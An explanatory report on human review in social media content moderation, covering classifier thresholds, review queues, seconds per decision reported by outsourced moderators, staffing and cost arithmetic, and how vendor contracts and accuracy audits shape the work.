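# Human review in content moderation: time per decision, outsourcing, and whether it checks automated decisions

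## How a post reaches a human moderator

Content moderation is deciding whether a post or account on an online platform stays up, loses visibility or comes down, under the platform's rules or the law. Large social media platforms divide this work between software and paid human moderators. Much of the software consists of classifiers, machine-learning systems that score how likely a post is to break a given rule. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok rely on tens of thousands of moderators, according to *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a paper by two Meta employees and two academics. Vendors, the outsourcing firms that employ moderators for platforms, do a large part of the work from countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, according to *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn,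 2025).

Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will stay at the centre of its approach while AI takes over more of the enforcement. The value of that promise depends on the stage at which people are involved and what they can change.

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) publicly outlines the process. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. They took part voluntarily, and Ofcom invited them to comment on the accuracy of its description. Ofcom says its account is simplified and may not match any one service exactly. The report is therefore a good guide to the order of the steps but weak evidence of how well any company carries them out.

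### From upload to appeal

A user might write "I'm going to kill you for this" under a friend's holiday photograph. Facebook bans language that incites serious violence, but it also recognises in its policy that people threaten each other as a joke, so the words alone are little help in deciding whether the comment breaks the rules.

Before the comment appears, software may compare it with databases of known banned material. For images and video, it usually uses hashing, which turns a file into a string of characters that works as a fingerprint. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) gives the example of PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material. A match blocks publication, but near-copies are harder to classify. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading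 health headline, a screenshot of the same headline with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true. The software must match loosely enough to catch the screenshot without removing the accurate version.

The holiday comment matches nothing and goes live within seconds. It can then come to the platform's attention through a high score from a classifier or a report from a user, who typically picks from a list the rule it seems to break. On some services the classifier runs just before publication, which Ofcom thinks makes little difference to users. At Meta, one model makes the prediction, and a separate enforcement system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a moderator.

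A post sent to a moderator becomes a job in a review queue, an ordered list of posts awaiting human review. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a study of Meta's system, the moderator can then keep the post, remove it, transfer the job to another queue or return it to the same one. Difficult cases can also be escalated to specialists with more time, context and authority. If the post is removed, its author can normally appeal and may be able to add an explanation. The platform then either restores the post or confirms the removal. Some services also let the person who reported a post appeal against a decision to leave it up.

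Some services work differently. Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life have said that their staff look at everything before publication, a practice Ofcom calls uncommon. Reddit leaves each community's own rules to volunteers.

### The thresholds

Whether a person sees the comment at all depends mostly on its score. In the simplest arrangement the score *s* runs from 0 to 1 and the platform picks two cut-off points, a lower one *L* and an upper one *U*:

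- if *s* is at or above *U*, software removes the post without asking anyone;
- if *s* lies between *L* and *U*, the post goes to a moderator;
- if *s* is below *L*, nothing happens unless somebody reports the post.

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the upper part of this scheme. Software may remove a post it rates as almost certain to break the rules, and less certain cases go to people in order of priority. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) treats the two ends as separate problems. For user-reported posts, the threshold applies to the estimated probability of harm, and posts below it go to a moderator. For the stream of all new posts, which is too large for any workforce to read, the threshold applies to the estimated probability that a post is harmless, and posts above it skip inspection.

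Real systems differ from this scheme. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) describes a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement that had two thresholds. Software could act without a person at both, hiding posts that scored above the lower threshold and deleting posts that scored above the higher one, with a warning to the user.

Suppose the platform sets *U* at 0.95 and the scores are well calibrated, so that 95 per cent of the posts scoring 0.95 break the rule. Then one in twenty posts with that score do not break it, and the platform removes them before a moderator has looked at them. Lowering *U* saves moderators' time but causes more of these mistaken removals. Raising it sends more posts to the queue, and harmful ones stay up while they wait for review.

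Platforms automate removals more for some rules than for others. Pinterest attributed 99 per cent of its spam removals in late 2022 to fully automated tools, compared with 3 per cent of its self-harm removals, according to figures that Ofcom collected. The use of automation also changes over time. Some companies relied more on automatic removal early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they were short of moderators. But in January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence from its filters before they took a post down, and would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. Kayyali calls that reliance on reports anachronistic.

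A score in the middle band no longer guarantees that a person will review the post. Meta said AI was doing half of its content review by June 2026, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### Who waits, and who never gets seen

Platforms once worked through reports roughly in the order they came in. Ofcom points out that under this system, a harmful post spreading to millions has to wait behind every older complaint, however trivial. Meta now ranks posts by severity (how much harm could follow), virality (how fast people are sharing the post) and the likelihood that the post breaks a rule. User reports and classifier detections are ranked together, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). When a moderator becomes free, software picks a queue that suits that person's language and skills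 and assigns them the job at the top.

Gocmen and colleagues list three formulas that platforms use for such rankings. One ranks posts by the probability of a violation, *p*. Another multiplies *p* by the views a post gathered in the most recent period, and a third multiplies *p* by the views it will probably gather from now on. If one post has *p* = 0.9 and 1,000 views to come, and another has *p* = 0.3 and 100,000 views to come, the first ranks higher by probability alone. The second ranks higher by expected violating views, with a score of 30,000 against 900. Severity can be a further multiplier. One metric in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* adds a constant to the predicted views and multiplies the sum by severity, so that a grave threat gets some priority even if few people will see it.

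These rankings aim to minimise the number of times people see material that breaks the rules. Gocmen and colleagues propose a better ranking with the same goal. In their simulations, it saved 11 to 20 per cent of reviewer hours for the same reduction in violating views, though they had to combine real YouTube view counts with invented violation probabilities. The goal is sensible, but it does little to help moderators catch posts that a classifier has wrongly removed. Those posts gather no more views, so either of the view-based formulas gives them almost no priority. A platform that wants people to review them has to select them by some other rule.

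A reported post may never reach a human moderator. Meta says in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024) that where its technology can analyse a reported post, it will automatically act on the post or leave it alone. Automation also handles repeat reports of the same thing. On some platforms, a post reaches moderators only after enough users have complained, according to SHARE Foundation's *Forgotten humans-in-the-loop*. A post ranked low for review may also never be reviewed, and Gocmen and colleagues' measure of success has to allow for such posts. Meta defends its approach by saying that moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or plainly harmless posts. That is probably true, but a user who gets a reply to a report still cannot infer that anyone read it.

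### Four jobs that share a name

When a platform says that people review its decisions, it may have any of four jobs in mind.

In the most familiar case, a moderator decides before the platform acts. The holiday comment scores 0.6 and stays online, perhaps demoted, while it waits for review. Software has selected and queued it, but nobody has ruled on it yet, so the moderator decides what happens to it.

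A moderator may also review a post that a classifier has already removed and decide whether to reverse the removal. In Ofcom's outline, human review "may or may not take place" after an automatic removal. At Meta, a borderline post removed by a classifier may join the review queue, depending on its type, how many views it had and whether its score fell below a threshold that staff set by hand. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation study of moderation queues, used the same three criteria. The threshold selects the removals with the lowest confidence scores, where most errors should be, but it misses high-confidence errors, such as the removal of a joke that uses the exact words of a threat.

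An appeal starts only when a user objects, so someone who doesn't notice a removal, or gives up, gets no review. Under Meta's 2026 plan, people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users will still be able to appeal decisions on single posts, but the plan includes no commitment that people will decide those appeals.

In the last job, labelling data and auditing samples, people classify posts so that engineers can train a classifier or measure its precision, the share of flagged posts that do break the rule. *QUEST* describes platforms sending a sample of what their classifiers detect to human labelling queues for this purpose. Some labellers are not moderators. On Toloka, a piecework site run by the Russian company Yandex, people have sorted images into categories such as "violence" and "doesn't contain porn" for small payments. An audit can show that a classifier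 is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but it doesn't restore wrongly removed posts outside the sample.

Meta says that every decision a reviewer makes also trains its technology, so the same decision can count as both a ruling on a post and a training label. The total number of human reviews is therefore a poor measure of how many automated decisions a person could have corrected.

### Quasi-automation and four tests

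A person can hold any of these jobs without affecting the outcome. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system quasi-automated when it is automatic except that it includes people as a rubber stamp. In one of his three examples, the driver of a partly self-driving car is formally in charge but needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, by which time the accident has happened. In another, police at a border can in theory ignore a computer's suggestion to search a passenger, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because each search also serves to test the system.

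Wagner's third example is Facebook, where moderators saw what an algorithm had selected for them and had a few seconds for each item, while another algorithm checked their answers for consistency. Wagner accepts that they did some things software could not yet do, but he suspects that they were also there to give an impression of human agency where there was very little. Companies also have a legal motive for this, since rules on fully automated decisions may not apply once a person takes part.

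Wagner's evidence about Facebook is thin. He measured nothing himself and relied on press reports, other people's research and what he calls anecdotal accounts. The label "rubber stamp" also fits some of the four jobs better than others. Meta says its reviewers used to work mainly on users' complaints, where there was often no automated decision to approve. For that work, Wagner's concern is about haste and who picks the cases. His idea applies most directly to checks on automatic removals and to appeals against them.

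Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation: the operator's time, qualifications, legal liability, psychological and other support, need to adapt to the system, access to information, and authority to change the decision, which the operator should use regularly. Poor training or support helps to explain why a check fails. To establish whether it fails, four tests drawn from the list are enough, once the last criterion is split in two:

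1. Time: can the moderator take in the post and weigh its context before the next one arrives?
2. Information: can the moderator see what the decision turns on?
3. Authority: is the moderator free to reject the machine's verdict, in practice as well as on paper?
4. Disagreement: do moderators in fact reject such verdicts when the verdicts are wrong?

Human review that exists formally but rarely could, or rarely does, change a wrong automated decision is nominal review.

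The information test matters because a moderator who sees only the text of the holiday comment has to guess what it means. The meaning depends on the friendship, the photograph and the replies underneath. Meta says in *How review teams work* (2024) that bullying is hard to judge because it often reflects personal relationships, and that it gives reviewers additional information "when necessary".

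Moderators should rarely disagree with a good classifier, so the disagreement test needs more care than Wagner gives it. He holds that if operators only very rarely disagree with the machine, their agency is very probably insufficient. If 98 per cent of a classifier's removals are correct, a faultless moderator who checks 10,000 of them will reverse 200, while one who approves every removal will reverse none. A moderator who reverses 20 has missed at least 180 mistakes, but nobody could tell this from the overturn rate (the share of contested decisions that a later review reverses) without knowing how often the classifier errs. Measuring that error rate takes a separate audit, preferably by people who have not seen the classifier's decisions.

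Records of the moderators' reasoning would also help, but Meta's have been sparse. In one case before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its decisions, two moderators had wrongly removed the same post. Meta could not explain why, because it required moderators to record only the category they had chosen.

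## How many seconds a decision gets

Time is the easiest of the four tests for nominal review to quantify. Vendors track average handling time, the mean number of seconds a moderator spends on one item, and often make it a target. Nearly all the figures below come from moderators who described their shifts to journalists or researchers, so interpreting them requires some arithmetic and caution.

### What moderators report

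*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, drew on interviews with former Facebook moderators. One of them, Christopher Gray, started in 2017 at CPL Resources, a vendor in Dublin. His first queue was pornography, and he marked each image "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing". He said CPL's team leaders set a daily "game plan" for the number of items, with an average handling time of 30 to 60 seconds. That came to 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift, or 36 to 48 seconds each if he worked without a pause. With an hour off for breaks and a meal, he would have had 32 to 42 seconds each. When the queue backed up, he got through 1,000 items in a shift.

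TikTok's moderators mostly describe less time than that. Samira worked in Morocco for the vendor Majorel, in a pilot programme for TikTok's live streams that she joined in July 2020, according to Legit.ng's *'Every Day Is a Nightmare, but We Must Survive'*. Her quota began at 200 videos an hour, and three months later her manager raised it, leaving her 10 seconds for each. Fight the New Drug's *The Horrifying Videos Overseas TikTok Moderators are Exposed To* (2022) gives the new quota as 360 an hour. Middle East Eye's *Violent TikTok images are traumatising Moroccan content moderators* repeats the 200 an hour and the 10 seconds. All three pages retell one Business Insider investigation, so they amount to a single testimony. The 360 figure comes from a campaign group against pornography, but it is consistent with 10 seconds per video if there is no time between videos.

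The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) draws on nine people who moderated TikTok from Bogotá for Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. One of them, Álvaro, had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each. He worked from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. with two hours of breaks, which would allow 28 seconds a video. The article doesn't explain the other 13 seconds, though he may have spent some of them choosing which policy a video broke. When he managed only 700 videos in a shift, or one every 36 seconds, he received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance". Other moderators had targets of 900 to 1,000 a day, and one who handled videos of up to a minute had a target of 200 to 250.

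The newest figures come from *Unveiling*, for which Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven people who worked on TikTok in London, before the company's mass layoffs of August 2025. The workers described an initial target of 1,000 videos a day, which later became 172 an hour, or just under 21 seconds each. That would be 1,376 videos over an eight-hour day.

The table converts the figures in each account to seconds per item, using an eight-hour day for Dublin and for London's daily target, and a seven-hour day for Bogotá.

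| Platform and vendor | Country and period | Material | Reported pace | Seconds per item | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, CPL | Ireland, from 2017 | Images and other posts, at first pornography | 600–800 a shift | 36–48 | Testimony of one former moderator, in Barrett |
| TikTok, Majorel | Morocco, 2020 | Live-stream pilot | 200 an hour, later 360 | 18, later 10 | Testimony of one former moderator, relayed by Fight the New Drug |
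| TikTok, Teleperformance | Colombia, 2022 | Videos | 900 a day | 28 (about 15 to view) | Testimony of one moderator, in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| TikTok, Teleperformance | Colombia, 2022 | Videos of up to a minute | 200–250 a shift | 101–126 | Testimony of another moderator, same article |
| TikTok, London office | UK, to mid-2025 | Videos | 1,000 a day, later 172 an hour | 29, later 21 | Eleven interviews, in Gebrekidan |

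Every row is based on testimony, and some of the people or groups behind it had a stake in the findings. Gray had sued Facebook and CPL for damages six months before Barrett's report came out, and a trade union supported Gebrekidan's study. But moderators in Bogotá and London, working for different employers, gave almost the same daily target for the same platform, which supports their accounts. Companies could also use their logs to disprove a false figure quickly.

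Velez and Young, two moderators who sued TikTok in March 2022, alleged that they had to review hundreds of "highly toxic and extremely disturbing" videos every week (Michigan Public, 2022). That figure counts only the worst material, so it can't be used to estimate the time an ordinary decision takes.

### What an average hides

A moderator who averages 30 seconds per post can spend much longer on the hard ones. If a moderator has 50 minutes for 100 posts, and 80 of them are obvious and take 10 seconds each, the other 20 can get 110 seconds each. Real queues do contain easy items. Barrett's interviewees said that users uploaded some of the worst images hundreds or even thousands of times. A moderator who has already seen an image needs little time to recognise it.

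If a classifier removes those 80 obvious posts before reviewers see them and the target stays at 30 seconds, reviewers have almost three quarters less time for each difficult post. A platform can therefore make the work more hurried without changing its target, by automating more of the clear cases. None of the accounts in the table gives the mix of obvious and difficult posts in the queue alongside the target, so it is hard to compare them fairly.

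Whether moderators can save time on one post and spend it on another depends on how the employer counts their work. A daily total gives them the most flexibility. At London's 172 videos an hour, a moderator who spends five minutes on one hard case still has 19 seconds for each of the others. Ten such cases in an hour would leave under four seconds each for the rest. If Samira's manager applied her 10 seconds to each video separately, she could not shift time between videos.

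The London moderators' employer also tracked utilisation, the share of a shift they spent on the queue, and one moderator told Gebrekidan that even a trip to the bathroom lowered the score. Workers in the same study had one minute to check the policy guidelines and decide which applied. If they used that minute on every video, they could review no more than 60 an hour, so at the target rate of 172 they must have decided most cases from memory.

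The length of a video limits how quickly a moderator can review it. A one-minute video takes 30 seconds to watch even at double speed. The London moderators had to watch each video in full and mostly did so at double speed. At 21 seconds a video, they could do this only if the average video lasted 42 seconds or less and the decision took no time. If each decision took five seconds, the average video could last at most 32 seconds. When videos run longer, the moderator has to skip footage, play it faster or miss the target.

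Teleperformance seems to have recognised this in Bogotá, since the moderator with longer videos had a much lower quota. At 200 to 250 videos a shift, the moderator could watch a full minute at normal speed and have at least 40 seconds left to think. This is the only pace in the table that clearly allows enough time to view the material it covers. Whether 40 seconds is enough to weigh the context depends on the case.

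Time-per-item figures are hardest to apply to live streams. One London moderator said she had to watch a whole stream even if it lasted several hours, while moderators in the Moroccan pilot reportedly had 10 seconds per item by the end. These can't be the same task. The Moroccan moderators may have been judging short clips or brief glimpses of streams, in which case they had 10 seconds for each clip or glimpse rather than for a whole broadcast.

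### From seconds to headcount

The time a decision gets is tied to the number of people a platform pays. A moderator who works *h* productive hours a day has 3,600 × *h* seconds. If each item takes *t* seconds on average, that person clears 3,600 × *h* / *t* items. A platform with *V* items a day therefore needs

*N* = *V* × *t* / (3,600 × *h*)

moderators at work. The equation also runs backwards. Given the workforce and the number of items, the average time follows: *t* = 3,600 × *h* × *N* / *V*.

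Facebook's figures for 2020 give a rough estimate of the time available per item. Users and software reported more than three million items a day on Facebook as possible violations, according to Barrett, and 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. That is about 200 items per person each day, so in an eight-hour day each item could have had about 144 seconds. Gray remembered reviewing three to four times as many items, with a quarter to a third of that time for each.

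Some of the gap arises because the 15,000 employees do not all work on the same day. If 60 per cent do, which is about what a five-day week with holidays and sick leave allows, 9,000 people share the three million items and have 333 each. Breaks, training and meetings might leave six and a half hours of an eight-hour day for looking at posts, which brings the time down to 70 seconds per item. Time for recovery would not lower it much further. The journalist Casey Newton found that Facebook moderators at the vendor Cognizant in Arizona had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day.

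The count of items is unreliable too, and could be too low or too high. The three million figure leaves out Instagram, although the 15,000 moderators include the people who reviewed its posts. It also counts each post once, even though a post that moves to another queue or comes back on appeal needs a second decision. But software closes some reports without a person, which would leave moderators with fewer items and more time for each. Barrett writes only of what would follow *if* moderators reviewed all three million.

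If 9,000 people each made 700 decisions a day, they would have made 6.3 million decisions a day in total. To reach that total, Instagram and repeat reviews would have had to more than double the load. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it. Facebook would not even tell Barrett what share of its moderators it outsourced.

Gray's figures are also older than the 2020 headcount. He started in 2017, the year Mark Zuckerberg announced an increase to 7,500 moderators, half the 2020 number. Three million items among 7,500 people would have meant 400 each, though the volume in 2017 may have been different. Gray also worked in only one office, at first on a queue of still images, which are quick to review. The 144 seconds is best read as the average time available per item if every moderator on Facebook's payroll had been working. It doesn't show that any moderator had that long, and Gray's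 count of 700 may not have been typical of the company.

The equation is more reliable for comparing one pace with another than for estimating total staff, because errors in *V* and *h* change both estimates by the same proportion. Going from 20 seconds an item to two minutes takes six times the staff, whatever the other assumptions. With three million items and eight productive hours, that means 12,500 people at work instead of 2,083. At six and a half hours, the numbers rise to 15,385 and 2,564. If only 60 per cent of employees are at work on a given day, the payroll has to be about 25,600 at two minutes an item and 4,300 at 20 seconds.

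Barrett recommended that Facebook double its number of moderators to give them more time for difficult decisions. On the same assumptions, going from 15,000 moderators to 30,000 would have raised the time per item from about 70 seconds to about 140, as long as the volume of items stayed the same.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) examines that last condition for patent offices, courts and academic journals. It starts from the same product, the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs, which must not exceed the time available. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth rate is an illustration.

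Unlike a patent office, a social media platform sets the thresholds that determine which posts reach a person, so it can also cut *V* instead of raising *N*. To give each item two minutes instead of 20 seconds with the same staff, the platform would have to send moderators only one in six of the posts they now review, and let software settle the rest or leave them alone. Moderators would decide more carefully, but on far fewer posts. A platform that announces longer review times should therefore also say how many posts still get a review.

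### Do quotas exist?

Barrett reports Facebook's position that its contractors do not enforce quotas and encourage reviewers to take as much time as they need. Gray says that CPL's team leaders gave him a target number every day. Both statements could be true of a single post, because a moderator with a daily target can spend five minutes on a difficult case without being interrupted. But if the target allows 30 seconds per post, that moderator will be four and a half minutes behind at the end of the shift.

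Some of Barrett's evidence supports Facebook. Gray and Sean Burke, another former CPL moderator, lost their jobs for allegedly failing to meet accuracy standards. Neither seems to have lost his job for being slow, so CPL may have treated the daily number as a plan and penalized only errors.

In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo (2022) investigated the Nairobi office where the vendor Sama moderated Facebook for the region. His magazine, *Time*, obtained copies of several moderators' performance reviews. TechCabal's *Facebook under fire for poor treatment of African content moderators* reports that the reviews measured moderators against targets for average time spent as well as quality, and concludes that they contradict Facebook's public statement. The reviews are stronger evidence than memory because the employer wrote them. A target for average time is compatible with a denial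 that each item has a fixed limit, but it is much harder to reconcile with the advice to take as long as necessary, since moderators know that their average will appear in their next review.

There is also reason to doubt that any large operation runs without a time budget. To decide how many reviewers to hire for next month's queue, a platform or vendor has to assume an average time per decision, the *t* in the staffing equation, whether or not it tells the reviewers. If they take much longer than that, the queue grows and harmful posts stay up, even if the company disciplines no one for it.

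The Bureau of Investigative Journalism sent TikTok and Teleperformance detailed lists of allegations. Both issued general statements about wellbeing without responding to the allegations, so neither disputed the figure of 900 videos a day. If Álvaro correctly described his notice for reaching only 700, the 900 was a quota in the ordinary sense of the word. Facebook's denial is plausible only in the narrow sense that no individual item has a time limit, while a slow average is still addressed in a moderator's performance review. Facebook could settle the question by publishing handling times for each queue, including how much they vary. It refused Barrett's repeated requests to visit a moderation site.

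### What slower review would cost

Cost is the obvious objection to giving moderators more time. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost for hate speech on Twitter, now X. They started from every public tweet posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet in a sample of 540,000, covering eight languages and four countries. From these labels, the researchers estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets in the sample were still online.

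No classifier the researchers tried could separate hateful tweets from others reliably enough to work without human review. The best ones still ranked tweets well, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. So the researchers simulated a queue in which software ranks the tweets and people make the decisions. The software multiplies each tweet's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from crowding out the rest.

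The simulated workforce follows the staffing equation, but with three moderators judging each tweet independently. Each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, which works out to 36 seconds per judgement and 108 seconds of paid time per tweet. The researchers chose three reviewers because their own annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as hate. They consider this set-up more generous than current practice, where a single reviewer or an algorithm often decides.

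This arrangement prevented 24.5 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets on average across six languages, using the moderator numbers that X reported in 2023 and assuming that 31 per cent of the work concerned hate speech. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, but there was almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Preventing 80 per cent of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9 per cent of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. The researchers assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusted it to local purchasing power elsewhere, down to $4.53 for Arabic. They left out management, training and premises. They also varied the two main assumptions:

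| Moderators per tweet | Tweets per moderator-hour | Paid seconds per tweet | Positions, all eight languages | Cost, all eight languages (% of revenue) | Cost, English only (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 18 | 3,611 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 36 | 7,222 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 200 | 54 | 10,832 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 108 | 21,665 | 7.9 | 1.3 |

Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines regulators can impose. Reviewing English tweets worldwide would cost 1.3 per cent of revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10 per cent of global turnover. Reviewing German tweets would cost about $21 million, less than half the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force. They conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits.

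On these assumptions, the conclusion looks sound for English and German but is weaker for all eight languages together. The 7.9 per cent cost is below the maximum British fine, though not by a statistically significant margin, and it exceeds the 6 per cent maximum under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The researchers reply that no single regulator governs all of that content. Reviewing enough tweets to find 80 per cent of the hateful ones, including those that hardly anyone saw, would cost 16.6 per cent of revenue. A maximum fine is also a generous benchmark, because a company weighs the fine it expects, not the largest one the law permits.

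Tonneau and colleagues' global cost estimate assumes that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. They took that speed from Barrett's figure of 600 to 800 items a day, which Barrett took from one man, Gray, recalling his shift in Dublin. They also tested speeds of 150 and 200 tweets an hour, but nothing slower than 100.

The cost of slower decisions is easy to estimate, because it rises in proportion to paid time. Having one moderator spend two minutes on each tweet would require about 24,000 positions and 8.8 per cent of revenue, or 1.4 per cent for English alone. That is only slightly more than it would cost to have three moderators spend 36 seconds each, and the single moderator would have time to read the thread. Three opinions protect against one person's mistake, but they help less when all three moderators lack the same context, as they would with a threat between friends.

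The simulation can't be used to choose between the two, because it assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review, in time to prevent exposure. In the simulation, doubling their speed therefore halves the cost and causes no extra mistakes. Research that Naito cites on patent examiners makes it doubtful that faster review causes no extra mistakes. Examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity.

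The estimate also covers only text, and most tweets are well under 280 characters. The Bogotá moderator who handled videos of up to a minute had a target of roughly 29 to 36 an hour, about a third of the simulated pace, so reviewing the same number of videos would take around three times as many people.

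## Outsourcing contracts, accuracy scores and pay

A platform that outsources moderation to a vendor controls the work through a contract, which sets the price and the service the platform expects. The vendor turns those expectations into targets for its staff. An estimated 100,000 people worldwide work for these vendors, according to Coda Story. Platforms and vendors rarely publish their contracts, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked records, financial filings and workers.

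### What the platform buys

The most detailed account is a 2021 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, of Facebook and its largest moderation vendor, the consulting firm Accenture. Adam Satariano and Mike Isaac interviewed more than 40 people, including current and former employees of both companies, and read internal documents. They found that Facebook's contracts with Accenture for moderation and other services were worth at least $500 million a year. Staffing records from May 2021 listed about 5,650 full-time moderators in seven cities, 70 per cent of them in Manila, Mumbai and Kuala Lumpur.

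Accenture's monthly invoices recorded the hours its moderators had worked and the volume of content they had reviewed, so Facebook could work out how many decisions it got for each hour it paid for. Facebook paid Accenture $50 or more an hour for each American moderator, while moderators' starting pay in some US cities was $18 an hour. A vendor also has to pay for supervisors, auditors, counsellors and offices out of the difference. Joshua Sklar, who moderated for Accenture in Austin, said he had reviewed 500 to 700 posts a shift. Over eight hours at $50, that comes to between 57 and 80 cents a decision. At the same rate, a decision that took two minutes would have cost $1.67.

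Slower review costs the platform more if the contract sets a fixed hourly rate, and reduces the vendor's earnings if it sets a fixed price per item. Some contracts mix the two. TaskUs' *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of another Meta vendor, describes its client agreements in general terms. Clients forecast how much work they will send, and the fees have a minimum and a maximum for periods when the actual volume differs from the forecast. Once the fees reach the maximum, the vendor presumably earns nothing more for extra posts. By the staffing equation, a vendor that receives 20 per cent more posts than it planned for must, without hiring, cut the average time per post by a sixth or let the queue grow.

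A growing queue can lengthen turnaround, the time between a post's arrival and the decision on it. A turnaround deadline helped push Facebook towards outsourcing. In 2007 the company agreed, in a settlement with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, to take down pornography within 24 hours of a user flagging it. The volume of work soon overwhelmed the employees doing it, and Facebook began to look for outside help.

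TaskUs' contracts typically run for one to three years. Some let the client leave "for convenience", meaning without having to show that the vendor was at fault. Meta supplied 26 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, across several kinds of service. TaskUs warns investors that it could lose clients if it falls short of their quality standards, and it builds dashboards that give clients live figures. A vendor in that position has good reason to pass each target down to its team leaders, even if the contract sets targets only for the operation as a whole. Accenture got only a small fraction of its revenue from Facebook. Yet when its chief executive, Julie Sweet, asked in 2019 whether the firm should give up some of the work, executives on the account argued that the client was too lucrative to lose, and Accenture kept the contracts.

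### Cognizant in Phoenix, 2019

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes how such targets affected individual moderators. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which had about 1,000 people moderating Facebook and Instagram at its Phoenix site. Cognizant had a two-year, $200 million moderation contract with Facebook, according to CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*, which relays a later report in Newton's publication, the Verge.

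One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. Four hundred posts at 30 seconds each take three hours and 20 minutes, well short of a full shift, so pace was probably not the main pressure on him. Facebook had told its vendors to put accuracy above every other measure. The target was 95 per cent, and a moderator who fell below it risked losing the job. Accenture employees described the same limit to the New York Times, which suggests that it came from Facebook rather than either vendor.

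A moderator with a question could raise a hand and wait for a "subject matter expert", a contractor who earned a dollar more an hour, but this took time. Some questions went on to Facebook, but every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged this, apparently because they feared annoying the client. Staff at the office then filled gaps in the rules themselves. For example, Facebook's rules did not explicitly ban images of erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader declared that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers depressed the skin.

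Sklar described a similar barrier at Accenture, where he said moderators risked a reprimand if they went to Facebook directly about a content problem. Facebook said that anyone filtering content could escalate concerns. Both accounts may be accurate, because a formal right to escalate is of little use to someone whose manager disapproves of using it. Under the four tests for nominal review, these moderators had the authority to remove a post but struggled to get the information they needed to decide.

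### How auditors compute the score

The accuracy score is the share of a moderator's audited decisions that match the auditor's. Miguel, a moderator at Cognizant, made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook selected 50 or 60 of them at random. A Cognizant quality assurance worker reviewed each selected decision. Facebook staff then audited some of the quality assurance worker's decisions, and both rounds counted toward the score.

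Moderators had to agree with the auditor on both whether a post broke the rules and which rule it broke. A moderator who correctly removed a post but picked the wrong reason got no credit, so the score could understate how often moderators reached the right outcome for the user.

The score could also overstate a moderator's accuracy. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct. Suppose that a moderator and an auditor choose between two possible answers, are each right on 90 per cent of posts, and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of posts) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent), so the score is 82 per cent. If they instead make the same mistakes, the score is 100 per cent, although the moderator is still right on only 90 per cent of posts. Shared training, or a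 shared misreading of a rule, can therefore raise the score without making the moderator more accurate.

There is a reasonable defence of scoring by agreement for the decisions that Facebook's staff audited. The rules belong to the platform, so its reading of them is as close to a correct answer as anyone can get, and users deserve the same treatment whichever moderator they get. This defence does not cover the other decisions, which were scored against the judgement of a colleague at the same vendor. The platform's reading could also change. When people began using a petrol-station emoji as slang for selling marijuana, Accenture's moderators deleted the posts. Facebook then told them to leave such posts up and later reversed itself, so a moderator who deleted them throughout would have been wrong for part of that time.

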